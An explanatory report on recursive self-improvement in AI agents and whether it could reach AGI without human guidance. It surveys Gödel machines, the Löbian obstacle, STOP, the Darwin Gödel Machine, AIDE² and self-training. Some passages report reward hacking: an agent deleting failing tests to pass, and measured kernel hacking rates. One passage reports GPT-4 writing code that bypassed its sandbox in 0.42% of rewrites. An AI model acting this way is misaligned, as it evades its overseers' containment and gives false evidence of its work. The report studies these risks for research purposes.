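# Could self-improving agents reach artificial general intelligence without human-designed guidance?

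## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, then uses the improvement to improve itself further. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment. Today, programs built on large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text) revise their own answers, train on data they have generated and rewrite parts of their own code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers about such systems. Nearly three quarters of the papers were from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. They complain that the field's terms ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") don't distinguish between very different ambitions.

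Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do the range of mental work that people can. The claim is that programs that start out good at a few narrow tasks could improve themselves until they reach AGI, without people guiding them. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what counts as "improvement", "self", "guidance" and "general".

### Agents and the changes they make

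An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. It consists of a base model and a harness. The base model is the trained network, whose learned numbers are called weights. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory, search procedures and checks that lets the model carry out tasks rather than only generate text. Under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, a model called once is not an agent, but the same model running in a loop with tools and memory is. An agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness, so *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system. It acknowledges the awkward result that a model then seems more intelligent when it gets a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator.

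The harness matters here because it is mostly ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness without the training run needed to change its weights.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a company's software. Its first fix fails the tests, so it reads the error message, tries again and passes. Only the answer has improved, because the agent starts the next task unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes extra computation, which can improve a result but typically makes no lasting change, from learning, which changes something stored.

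Now suppose the agent creates a file of notes, writes in it that the tests fail unless the database is running, and loads the file at the start of every later task. It then fixes the next fifty bugs faster. This is a lasting self-improvement because the agent has changed its harness, which is part of the agent, even though its weights are the same.

It could go on adding notes for years under a rule that its programmers wrote, and the rule would never get any better. Recursion starts when a change reaches the part that makes the changes. Say the agent finds that it never reuses its notes on single bugs. It edits its standing instructions so that from then on it records general causes and deletes notes that have not helped. Every later note comes out of the edited rule. The part of the system that proposes changes is the improver. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives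 It*, who also count evaluating, selecting and applying the changes as the improver's work, write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X$ is whatever changes, $I$ is the improver, $\Phi$ is the feedback and $k$ counts the rounds. In plain self-improvement $I$ stays fixed, while in recursive self-improvement $X$ includes $I$, so a changed improver makes the next change.

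The same effect can also come about less directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that edits its own code, so it uses the same skill to fix bugs and to rewrite itself. A note that makes it a better programmer may also make it better at improving itself, but it may not. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes this point about another agent that revises its own code, noting that higher scores alone don't show whether the agent's later rounds of revision got any better.

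All of this assumes a verifier, meaning something that can tell better from worse, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Chen and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of self-improvement, where "better" always means better according to some evaluator. In the example, the verifier is the test suite, and the agent might note down that deleting a failing test makes the suite pass. Its score would then rise while the software stayed broken. Researchers call this reward hacking. One defence is a held-out test, a set of tasks used only to check the result and never in the improvement process.

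### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asked what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. It could be the model, the model with its harness, the company that builds both, or the whole process of AI research. Salvaggio argues that where we draw this boundary affects what we can conclude about the system's abilities, because something has to generate the signal that drives the improvement loop and something has to change that signal. If either is outside the boundary, the system is getting outside help.

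It is reasonable to define the "self" in self-improvement broadly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a feedback process in technological development that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware together. No single program has to rewrite itself. By this definition, the process is arguably under way at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chen and colleagues report that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck. But organisations of engineers have always been able to improve themselves, so a broader definition makes self-improvement easier to show while providing less evidence about whether people are needed.

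*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) uses a narrower test, which is met when what changed includes the system running the loop (its weights, harness, memory or improver). An agent that tunes a separate model for a customer fails this test. An agent that trains its own successor is a borderline case, and it makes sense to count it once the successor takes over the loop. From here on, "the self" means the agent, base model and harness together, and any successors that take over its work, but not the staff.

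### Three grades of "without guidance"

People can guide an improvement process by supplying its goals, tasks, scores, selection rules, methods or data, or by making decisions while it runs. "Without human-designed guidance" could mean that any of these is absent, so it is useful to distinguish three meanings of the phrase, which differ in strictness.

The mildest is an unattended run, in which no person intervenes between start and finish. For example, the programmer starts the coding agent on Friday evening and comes back on Monday. Chen and colleagues sort systems roughly by this criterion. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, the signal is automatic and a person audits the outcome. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without review. Their scheme explicitly takes the objective as given, so a closed loop can run all weekend with an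 objective and a method that people wrote.

A stronger grade is an undesigned method, meaning that no person designed how the agent improves. If the programmers built the notes file and told the agent to keep it, they designed the method, even if the agent then ran unattended. If the agent was given only a text editor and its own code, and started keeping notes without being told to, there would be a better case for calling the method undesigned. One could still object that its base model had read a great deal about people who keep notes. Discovery will remain hard to tell apart from recall in a system trained on human writing.

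The strongest grade is an undesigned goal, where no person designed the goal, the tasks or the scoring. The bug-fixing agent falls far short of this, since customers reported the bugs and engineers wrote the tests. An agent at this grade would choose what to get better at and how to tell whether it had. Chen and colleagues call improvement "open-ended" when a system modifies its own criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed outside anchor. They describe such a process as divergent in principle, meaning it could go anywhere. This is a difficulty for the claim, which needs a reason to expect the process to lead to general intelligence.

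The grades are ordered by how demanding they are, but they are logically separate. For example, a person could supervise an agent, ready to shut it down, while it invented both its goals and its methods. All the grades allow for human origins and support. People built the first base model, trained it on human text and pay for the electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats autonomy as compatible with reliance on human infrastructure, as long as one specifies how much human involvement there is, and where.

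### How general is general?

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that can do most of the work people are paid for, and do it better than people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews this and eight other definitions before proposing its own, which grades systems on performance (how well they do compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that for a task like English composition, the comparison is with adults fluent in English. The tasks include learning new skills, but physical work is not required. Deployment is not required either, so a system that could do the work would qualify even if the law forbade anyone to use it.

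*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult, using a measure based on the psychology of human intelligence testing. It gives ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, a weight of 10% each, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the totals are mostly of historical interest. However, both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which is relevant to self-improvement. A notes file is a crude remedy for this, and whether it should count depends on whether one tests the model or the agent.

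An AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues measure basic cognitive abilities and deliberately leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how, so an AI with a perfect score might still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job. But their definition is stricter about gaps, because it requires a total score of 100%, while an AI that can do "most cognitive tasks" could still fail at quite a few.

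They also define Recursive AI, which carries out the entire cycle of AI research and development and produces markedly more advanced systems without human input. It could arrive before or after AGI, and separating the two is useful because it leaves open whether one leads to the other. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead defines its "AGI" level by sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse tests. Under that definition, asking whether self-improving agents could become AGI is close to asking whether they could keep improving themselves.

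In this report, AGI means AI that matches capable people across nearly the whole range of cognitive work. This is close to Competent AGI, but it requires "nearly the whole" range rather than "most" of it. The definition applies regardless of how the system reached that level.

### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for the claim looks like this:

1. Agents can make lasting changes to themselves that raise their performance.
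2. Some of these changes raise their ability to make further such changes.
3. The process does not stall below general ability.
4. The process needs no human-designed guidance.
5. Therefore, self-improving agents could reach AGI without human-designed guidance.

The first premise is well supported, and the second has some support. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen et al., 2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. It finds no demonstration yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

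The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the second supports less than one might expect. An agent could become a better improver every round and still level off if the remaining improvements got harder to find faster than the agent got better at finding them. An improver that never changes could also, in principle, reach general intelligence if it were good enough to begin with, in which case the second premise would be unnecessary.

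The fourth premise means little until someone specifies the grade of guidance. "Needs no guidance" is much easier to defend for a run that nobody attends than for a goal that nobody designed, and showing the first does not establish the second. All four premises must also be true of the same process. Progress at a large AI company is some evidence against an early stall, but people are involved throughout that process. A small program that improves itself overnight with nobody present is evidence about guidance, but it may soon stall. Together, these two cases do not show that a single process can both run without people and keep improving.

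There are two routes by which the third premise might come true, and each brings in an assumption of its own.

On the route by known methods, agents use improvement techniques that people have already found. They generate training data, filter it, train on it, build better tools and repeat. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think it plausible that a modest version of this is already happening, with AI creating or curating better training data for the next generation of models. This route also assumes that the existing techniques, applied with enough skill and computing power, are sufficient to reach AGI. It cannot satisfy the undesigned-method grade, because people designed the methods, but it could still be entirely unattended.

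On the route by new methods, agents discover techniques that nobody has found. This route requires more than relying on today's methods does, because better techniques must exist, agents must be able to find them before the old ones stop producing improvements, and there must be a way to recognise that a new technique is better, possibly after long and expensive trials. But it could still work if today's methods turn out to be too limited. The boundary between the two routes is blurry. A new setting for an old training procedure is hardly a discovery, but an unexpected combination of two old procedures might be. A real system could well use both routes.

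### An old hope and an old objection

The hope that a machine could improve itself is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing (1948) described machines that start out unformed, alter themselves and learn from experience under training, as children do. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing gave a practical reason for building one. At the rate Turing wrote code, about sixty people would need fifty years to write an intelligent program, so it would be quicker to program a child's mind and educate it. This proposal keeps the first premise but includes guidance, because the child machine has a teacher.

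The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the recursive step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", later described a "seed AI", a starting system that would set off this growth. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky considered improvement recursive if it increased the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

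Good's argument starts with a machine already above human level. Much later discussion also starts near that level. Genewein and colleagues, for example, treat recursive improvement mainly as a path from AGI to superintelligence. The claim here concerns an earlier stage, when the agents doing the improving are still worse than people at much of what improvement requires, so Good's argument does not apply to it.

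The standard objection is that it is a fallacy, the "bootstrap fallacy", to believe a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines this objection. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, but half a century of attempts had produced only programs that improved for a while and then stalled. There was a theoretical reason to expect this. Any learner has to favour some kinds of pattern over others, and stronger preferences make it learn faster but limit what it can learn. The ability to learn is also not enough by itself, since chimpanzees can learn but will never build an AI even at their own level.

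Hall nevertheless thought the fallacy charge went too far, because it generalised from systems that were all below the necessary level. Hall found the scientific community the most persuasive example. Individual scientists become fixed in their views and die, but science keeps replacing its own assumptions and shows no obvious upper limit. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but needs many minds at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than enthusiasts imagined.

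This is a pretty good reply to the sceptics, but it leaves the same gap in the case for the third premise as Good's argument does, since the members of the community are already as capable as people. Hall's argument from evolution is more relevant to the range below human ability. Evolution began with very simple organisms and should by rights have stalled at single cells, yet it went on to produce brains without anyone choosing the method or the goal. It also had billions of years and a test, survival, that took no effort to administer. Hall considered it an open problem whether software can use whatever kept evolution going.

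Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. But programming has since become one of the things language models do best, and agents need it to rewrite their own harnesses.

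## How does an agent rewrite its own code, and how much better does it get?

An agent that can program can edit its own harness, but it needs a way to tell which edits to keep. The strictest option is to require a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Later systems also rewrite themselves, but they replace the proof with a test.

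### Proof before change

The Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which works through pairs consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher runs until it proves a statement of the form

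$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{carry on with the present code})$$

The machine then makes the switch, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, since the present code might find a better rewrite later. So the machine accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. Because utility covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof already accounts for how a change affects all later changes, so the machine doesn't need to check separately whether a rewrite makes it better at improving itself.

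The proofs are hard to find. Suppose a coding agent considers giving itself a tool that runs a project's tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool suited to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove that the tool would help, because the proof would have to derive from the base model's billions of weights how the model will behave when offered the tool, on tasks nobody has seen yet.

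There are also limits in principle. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, applies this to a machine that searches all possible programs for a more intelligent one, since the search needs a test for intelligence. But the theorem only rules out a test that works on every program. A machine can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones it wrote with the proof in mind, and Yampolskiy grants that programs designed for a purpose avoid the problem. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events. Both replies seem right, and the practical difficulty with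 the testing tool is worse than any limit that follows from Rice's theorem.

Löb's theorem causes a subtler difficulty, about trust. Take a formal system $\Sigma$ that is at least strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In the form given by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem is

$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X), \text{ then } \Sigma \vdash X$$

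By the theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if this system can prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X. So it can prove that its own proofs of X are reliable only when it can prove X anyway. If it could prove this for every X, that would include 0 = 1, and it could then prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and acts whenever it proves that an action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would like to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions it can already prove safe itself, which leaves little point in having a smarter successor. It can prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), reporting a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains that a chain of such agents must use weaker and weaker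 logics. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine that speeds up its own proof searcher seems to face it too, because the benefit comes from later rewrites that the faster searcher will approve.

Logicians have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests, among other remedies, putting some of the machine's code off limits to rewriting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem. Amin proposes a more modest use of proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, arguing that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifications to carry proofs of chosen properties. It should be much easier to prove that a rewrite never breaks some fixed rule than to prove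 that it makes the agent more useful.

Yampolskiy also offers an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This argument uses "can" so broadly that a toddler can do calculus, since growing up and taking a course would be part of her solution.

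Yampolskiy takes a more serious argument from Matthew Mahoney. If a program improves itself without any outside input, anyone can reproduce its *n*th version from the first version and the number *n*. The shortest description of the program therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, so the program adds very little information to itself. A program with a short description can still be very capable. For example, the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play are enough to determine perfect chess. But the result is a reason to give a self-improving program information from outside itself, such as the results of tests.

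### Testing instead of proving

The replacement for proof is to change the agent, run it on some tasks and see whether its score goes up. This gives up certainty, and it doesn't take long-run effects into account as the Gödel machine does. Someone also has to decide what counts as better, and with a benchmark, that is whoever chooses the tasks. Yampolskiy, for example, asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

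Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with language models early on. Their improver is a short program that takes a task and a first solution, asks the model for better solutions and returns the best one. Its own score, $\hat u$, is the average score of the solutions it produces. They then gave the improver its own source code as the thing to improve:

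$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

Here $L$ is the language model and $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds. Each improver writes the next, so the process is recursive in the strict sense, but Zelikman and colleagues say it is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

The main task was to guess a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabelled. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over one to three rounds. An improver from a four-round run also did better than the original on five tasks it had not trained on. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. GPT-4 gave the improver strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on. In one case, a bug in the scoring let the loop record an accuracy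 of over 1,000%. In 0.42% of 10,000 trial rewrites, GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed the sandbox meant to contain it, and included comments about efficiency.

With GPT-3.5, the same loop made results worse on average, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. The model tended to propose reasonable ideas but implement them badly. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, predicted that machines that build machines would produce ever worse ones below a critical level of complexity, and that above it the process could become explosive. The GPT-3.5 results fit the predicted decline rather well. GPT-4 passed the threshold, but its few rounds of improvement were not explosive.

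STOP's improver is only a search routine, while *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a complete coding agent that both does the tasks and edits itself. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions and writes the next one. The best version is the one with the highest weighted sum of benchmark score (half), low cost (a quarter) and speed (a quarter). Over 15 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, on a set of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote itself tools for editing parts of them.

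The agent's score rose unevenly. It solved 47% of the problems at round 9, 27% at round 13 and 53% at round 14. With 50 problems, each score has a standard error of about seven points, so the overall rise is real, but most differences between neighbouring versions could be due to chance, which is a problem for a method that always builds on the highest-scoring version so far.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

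Even if scores were measured perfectly, always building on the highest-scoring agent could also miss much better ones, because reaching them may require an edit that first lowers the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore keeps an archive of every working agent it produces, and any of them can become the parent of a new agent.

In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add. It then receives the proposal as a programming task on its own code. The resulting child agent first attempts ten tasks. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent. The system tests more promising children further, with up to 200 tasks for the best ones on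 SWE-bench, because testing every child thoroughly would cost too much.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 turns, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, with a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Some of that gap is presumably due to selecting agents that did well on the 50 tasks by luck. The base model dates from 2024, so these scores are out of date.

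The improvements were sensible engineering changes, such as viewing files by line, replacing a particular string, and making several attempts and having a model choose among them. They also carried over to other models and benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the evolved harness, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19% in the original harness. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20%.

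Two comparisons bear on whether the recursion did any work. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never improved. Progress began well and soon tapered off. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest version, so a bad edit held back everything after it. The full system beat both. This is some of the evidence for the second premise, that agents can get better at improving themselves, though the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout. (A later system, Hyperagents, lets the rewrites reach the routine that proposes them.)

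The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score may be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Their system instead judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This recovers a little of the Gödel machine's focus on long-term results, but the system has to generate the descendants first.

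### AIDE²

The most thorough experiment of this kind so far is AIDE², from September 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI to improve a research agent, which is an agent that tries to make a piece of code score better on some metric (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a metric and a budget in dollars. It edits the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again until the money runs out, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent works in much the same way, but it edits the research agent's code, and its score is how well that agent performs.

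The two loops use different scores. While it works, the research agent sees only a public score for each task. The outer loop uses private scores, from data that the research agent never sees, and averages them into a grade:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $s_t$ is the private score of the solution the research agent submits for task $t$. A rewritten agent replaces the current best only if its grade is higher.

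Hidden scores make it harder for an agent to win by fitting the visible data too closely. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores, so a loop without hidden scores might have accepted them. The fixed budget covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the code, so an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more on each task.

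The tasks covered training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style optimisation problems and improving other agents' harnesses. Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agent and Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent. The run started from a deliberately simplified version of AIDE, Weco's earlier agent. For comparison, the researchers used Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years.

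In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent engineered by humans at Weco, so more than half of the gain was catching up with Weco's engineers. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the seven accepted in this run may partly reflect luck.

It is debatable whether the run was recursive. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, which Srikanth and colleagues call recursive self-improvement. But the same human-engineered agent did the editing throughout. In Liu and colleagues' notation, $X$ changed while $I$ stayed fixed. (Srikanth and colleagues also tried an evolved agent in the outer loop, with inconclusive results.) The run is good evidence that agents can improve agents of much the same design as themselves, but weaker evidence that these improvements make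 agents better at improving agents.

Picking the best of 100 noisy grades will overstate how good the winner is, so the tests on other benchmarks matter more than the grade. Srikanth and colleagues ran four agents on four benchmarks not used in selection. The number after each agent's name is the step at which it appeared, and the ranges are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
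|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Evolved, step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Evolved, step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents clearly beat the starting agent on every benchmark, but the comparison with the human-engineered agent is more mixed. The big win is on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline that did no better than the pared-down agent. The evidence that the human-engineered agent is strong comes from FML-Bench, where it outscored six other research agents, and the final evolved agent only ties with it there. The difference on MLE-Bench is about as large as its uncertainty.

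The weather result is the most interesting, even though it rests on one task and three runs per agent. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model, a task unlike any used during selection. Both evolved agents found the same family of numerical changes in every run. The starting agent and the human-engineered one reached something comparable in at most one run, so the benefit of the rewrites here was mostly reliability.

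The accepted rewrites changed how the agent searches and what it remembers. The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, which made it likely to get stuck. The final agent maintains five styles of solution, from "conservative" to "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort among them using a standard formula for balancing exploration against exploitation. Every five steps, it takes the best solution and develops it in a different style.

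The starting agent also put its entire history into many of its prompts, so those prompts grew as the run went on. The final agent includes a short summary of that history, and adds recurring error messages only when at least 15% of recent attempts had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

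Other changes were meant to make results more robust. One adds a reminder to each code-writing prompt that hidden data will decide the score. Another penalises suspiciously high scores, but it never altered a choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs. A third repairs a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed. This repair was good, but an agent that can change its own scoring could also use that ability to inflate its scores.

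None of these ideas is new to computer science, and most of the rejected proposals listed in the paper also resemble published methods. One of these kept competing solutions in separate groups that occasionally interbred, which lowered the grade by 0.021. Another used tournaments judged by a language model, which lowered it by 0.090. The system's contribution was identifying which known ideas helped this particular agent.

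Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task not used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips, and could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a real training program and counted a hack if it crashed or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up. The starting agent hacked at a rate of 55%, which fell to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-engineered agent hacked at a rate of 39%.

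This is encouraging, since a loop that selects for high scores could easily have produced agents that were better at cheating. But there were only 38 cases, so hacks fell from about 21 to about 12, which is about three fewer than for the human-engineered agent. The definition of a hack also includes honest failures, where a kernel doesn't work as well in a real program. The loop never measured reward hacking, but it did select for solutions that hold up on unseen data, which is closely related. The reminder about hidden data may also have helped, though we can't tell from the experiment which rewrites were responsible.

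### Can a better harness make up for a fixed model?

The weights stay the same in all of these systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that, for software agents, people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops of this kind. The obvious objection is that such a loop can't lead to general intelligence, because every idea and every line of code in it comes from the same network. A harness can call the network more often, supply it with the right information and check its outputs, but it can't give the network abilities it lacks. Progress should therefore level off at whatever the network can do when used well, and if that falls short of AGI, the agent will too. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect there are limits to what harness changes alone can achieve.

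In principle, the objection is too strong. A harness written in a general-purpose programming language can contain any program, including one that trains a better network. Even without training anything, a harness can accumulate tools and notes so that the model doesn't have to work everything out again. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, while writing, libraries and computers have vastly extended what people can do. But human brains also learn, whereas a frozen model has to reread its notes every time and can use only as much as fits in its context window. The remaining question is how far a harness can take a given model in practice, and the experiments provide some evidence.

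The gains can be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score roughly tripled in the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved. A better harness can even raise scores more than a better model does. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in AIDE²'s final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness. Estimates of these models' abilities based on the basic harness would have been far too low.

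But the large gains came from poor starting points. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with two simple tools. AIDE²'s starting agent wrote such long prompts that 48 of its larger-budget ALE-Bench runs overflowed the model's context window and stopped early. Fixing faults like these lets the model use ability it already had, and that ability is limited. On MLE-Bench, the final harness gave Fable 5 no measurable advantage over the starting one.

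Robeyns and colleagues similarly found little improvement when they tried their agent on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model inside the agent scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the full agent averaged 76%, so the harness may have hurt its performance. They suspect that crude instructions on how to reason interrupted a model that had already learned to reason better.

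The evolved agents also improved at only a few kinds of skill, namely searching, remembering and editing, and almost always on tasks where a program could score the answer. Those skills are useful in many fields, as the weather result suggests, but AGI requires nearly the whole range of cognitive work. No experiment here shows a harness giving a model an ability it lacked, such as visual perception.

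So the objection still holds in a weaker form. Rewriting the harness could plausibly be enough for a model that is already close to general intelligence to reach it, perhaps by giving the model a usable long-term memory. There is no sign that it would be enough for a model that is far away, and the STOP experiments suggest that a weak enough model can't even start improving itself this way. Zhang and colleagues propose extending the loop to the agent's own training script, so that it could also update the model. They left this for future work because training a model takes far more computing power than editing Python code.

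## Can a model improve its own weights without new human data?

If a better harness can't take a weak model to general intelligence, the model itself has to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes updating the model as slower than editing the harness but more stable. A new note or tool takes effect at once and is easy to undo, but a change to the weights applies to every later task and takes up no room in the prompt.

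Base models get most of their ability from text that people wrote. To improve without more of it, a model has to generate its own training data, and something has to make that data better than the model's usual output.

### Generate, filter, train

The simplest recipe, self-training, goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each of a large set of problems.
2. A verifier checks the answers and throws out the ones it judges wrong.
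3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the answers that passed.
4. The new model starts again at step 1.

In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues trained a language model this way on its own explanations, keeping those that led to the right answer. People had to supply problems with known answers but didn't have to write out the reasoning. A related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also uses the wrong answers, making them less likely and right answers more likely.

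Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent tries at a problem, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

With a perfect verifier, a model that is usually wrong can produce correct training examples for 94% of its problems. Training on these examples teaches the model to solve in one try problems that used to take several.

Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, all 30 right ones pass, along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

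$$\frac{30}{30 + 14} \approx 68\%$$

This is still more than twice as accurate as the model's raw output, because the verifier is better at recognising right answers than the model is at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) studies this advantage, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. *SPADE* (2026) describes a 2024 method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model judges its own answers and trains on the judgements. Without a separate verifier, the model can improve only if it judges answers better than it produces them.

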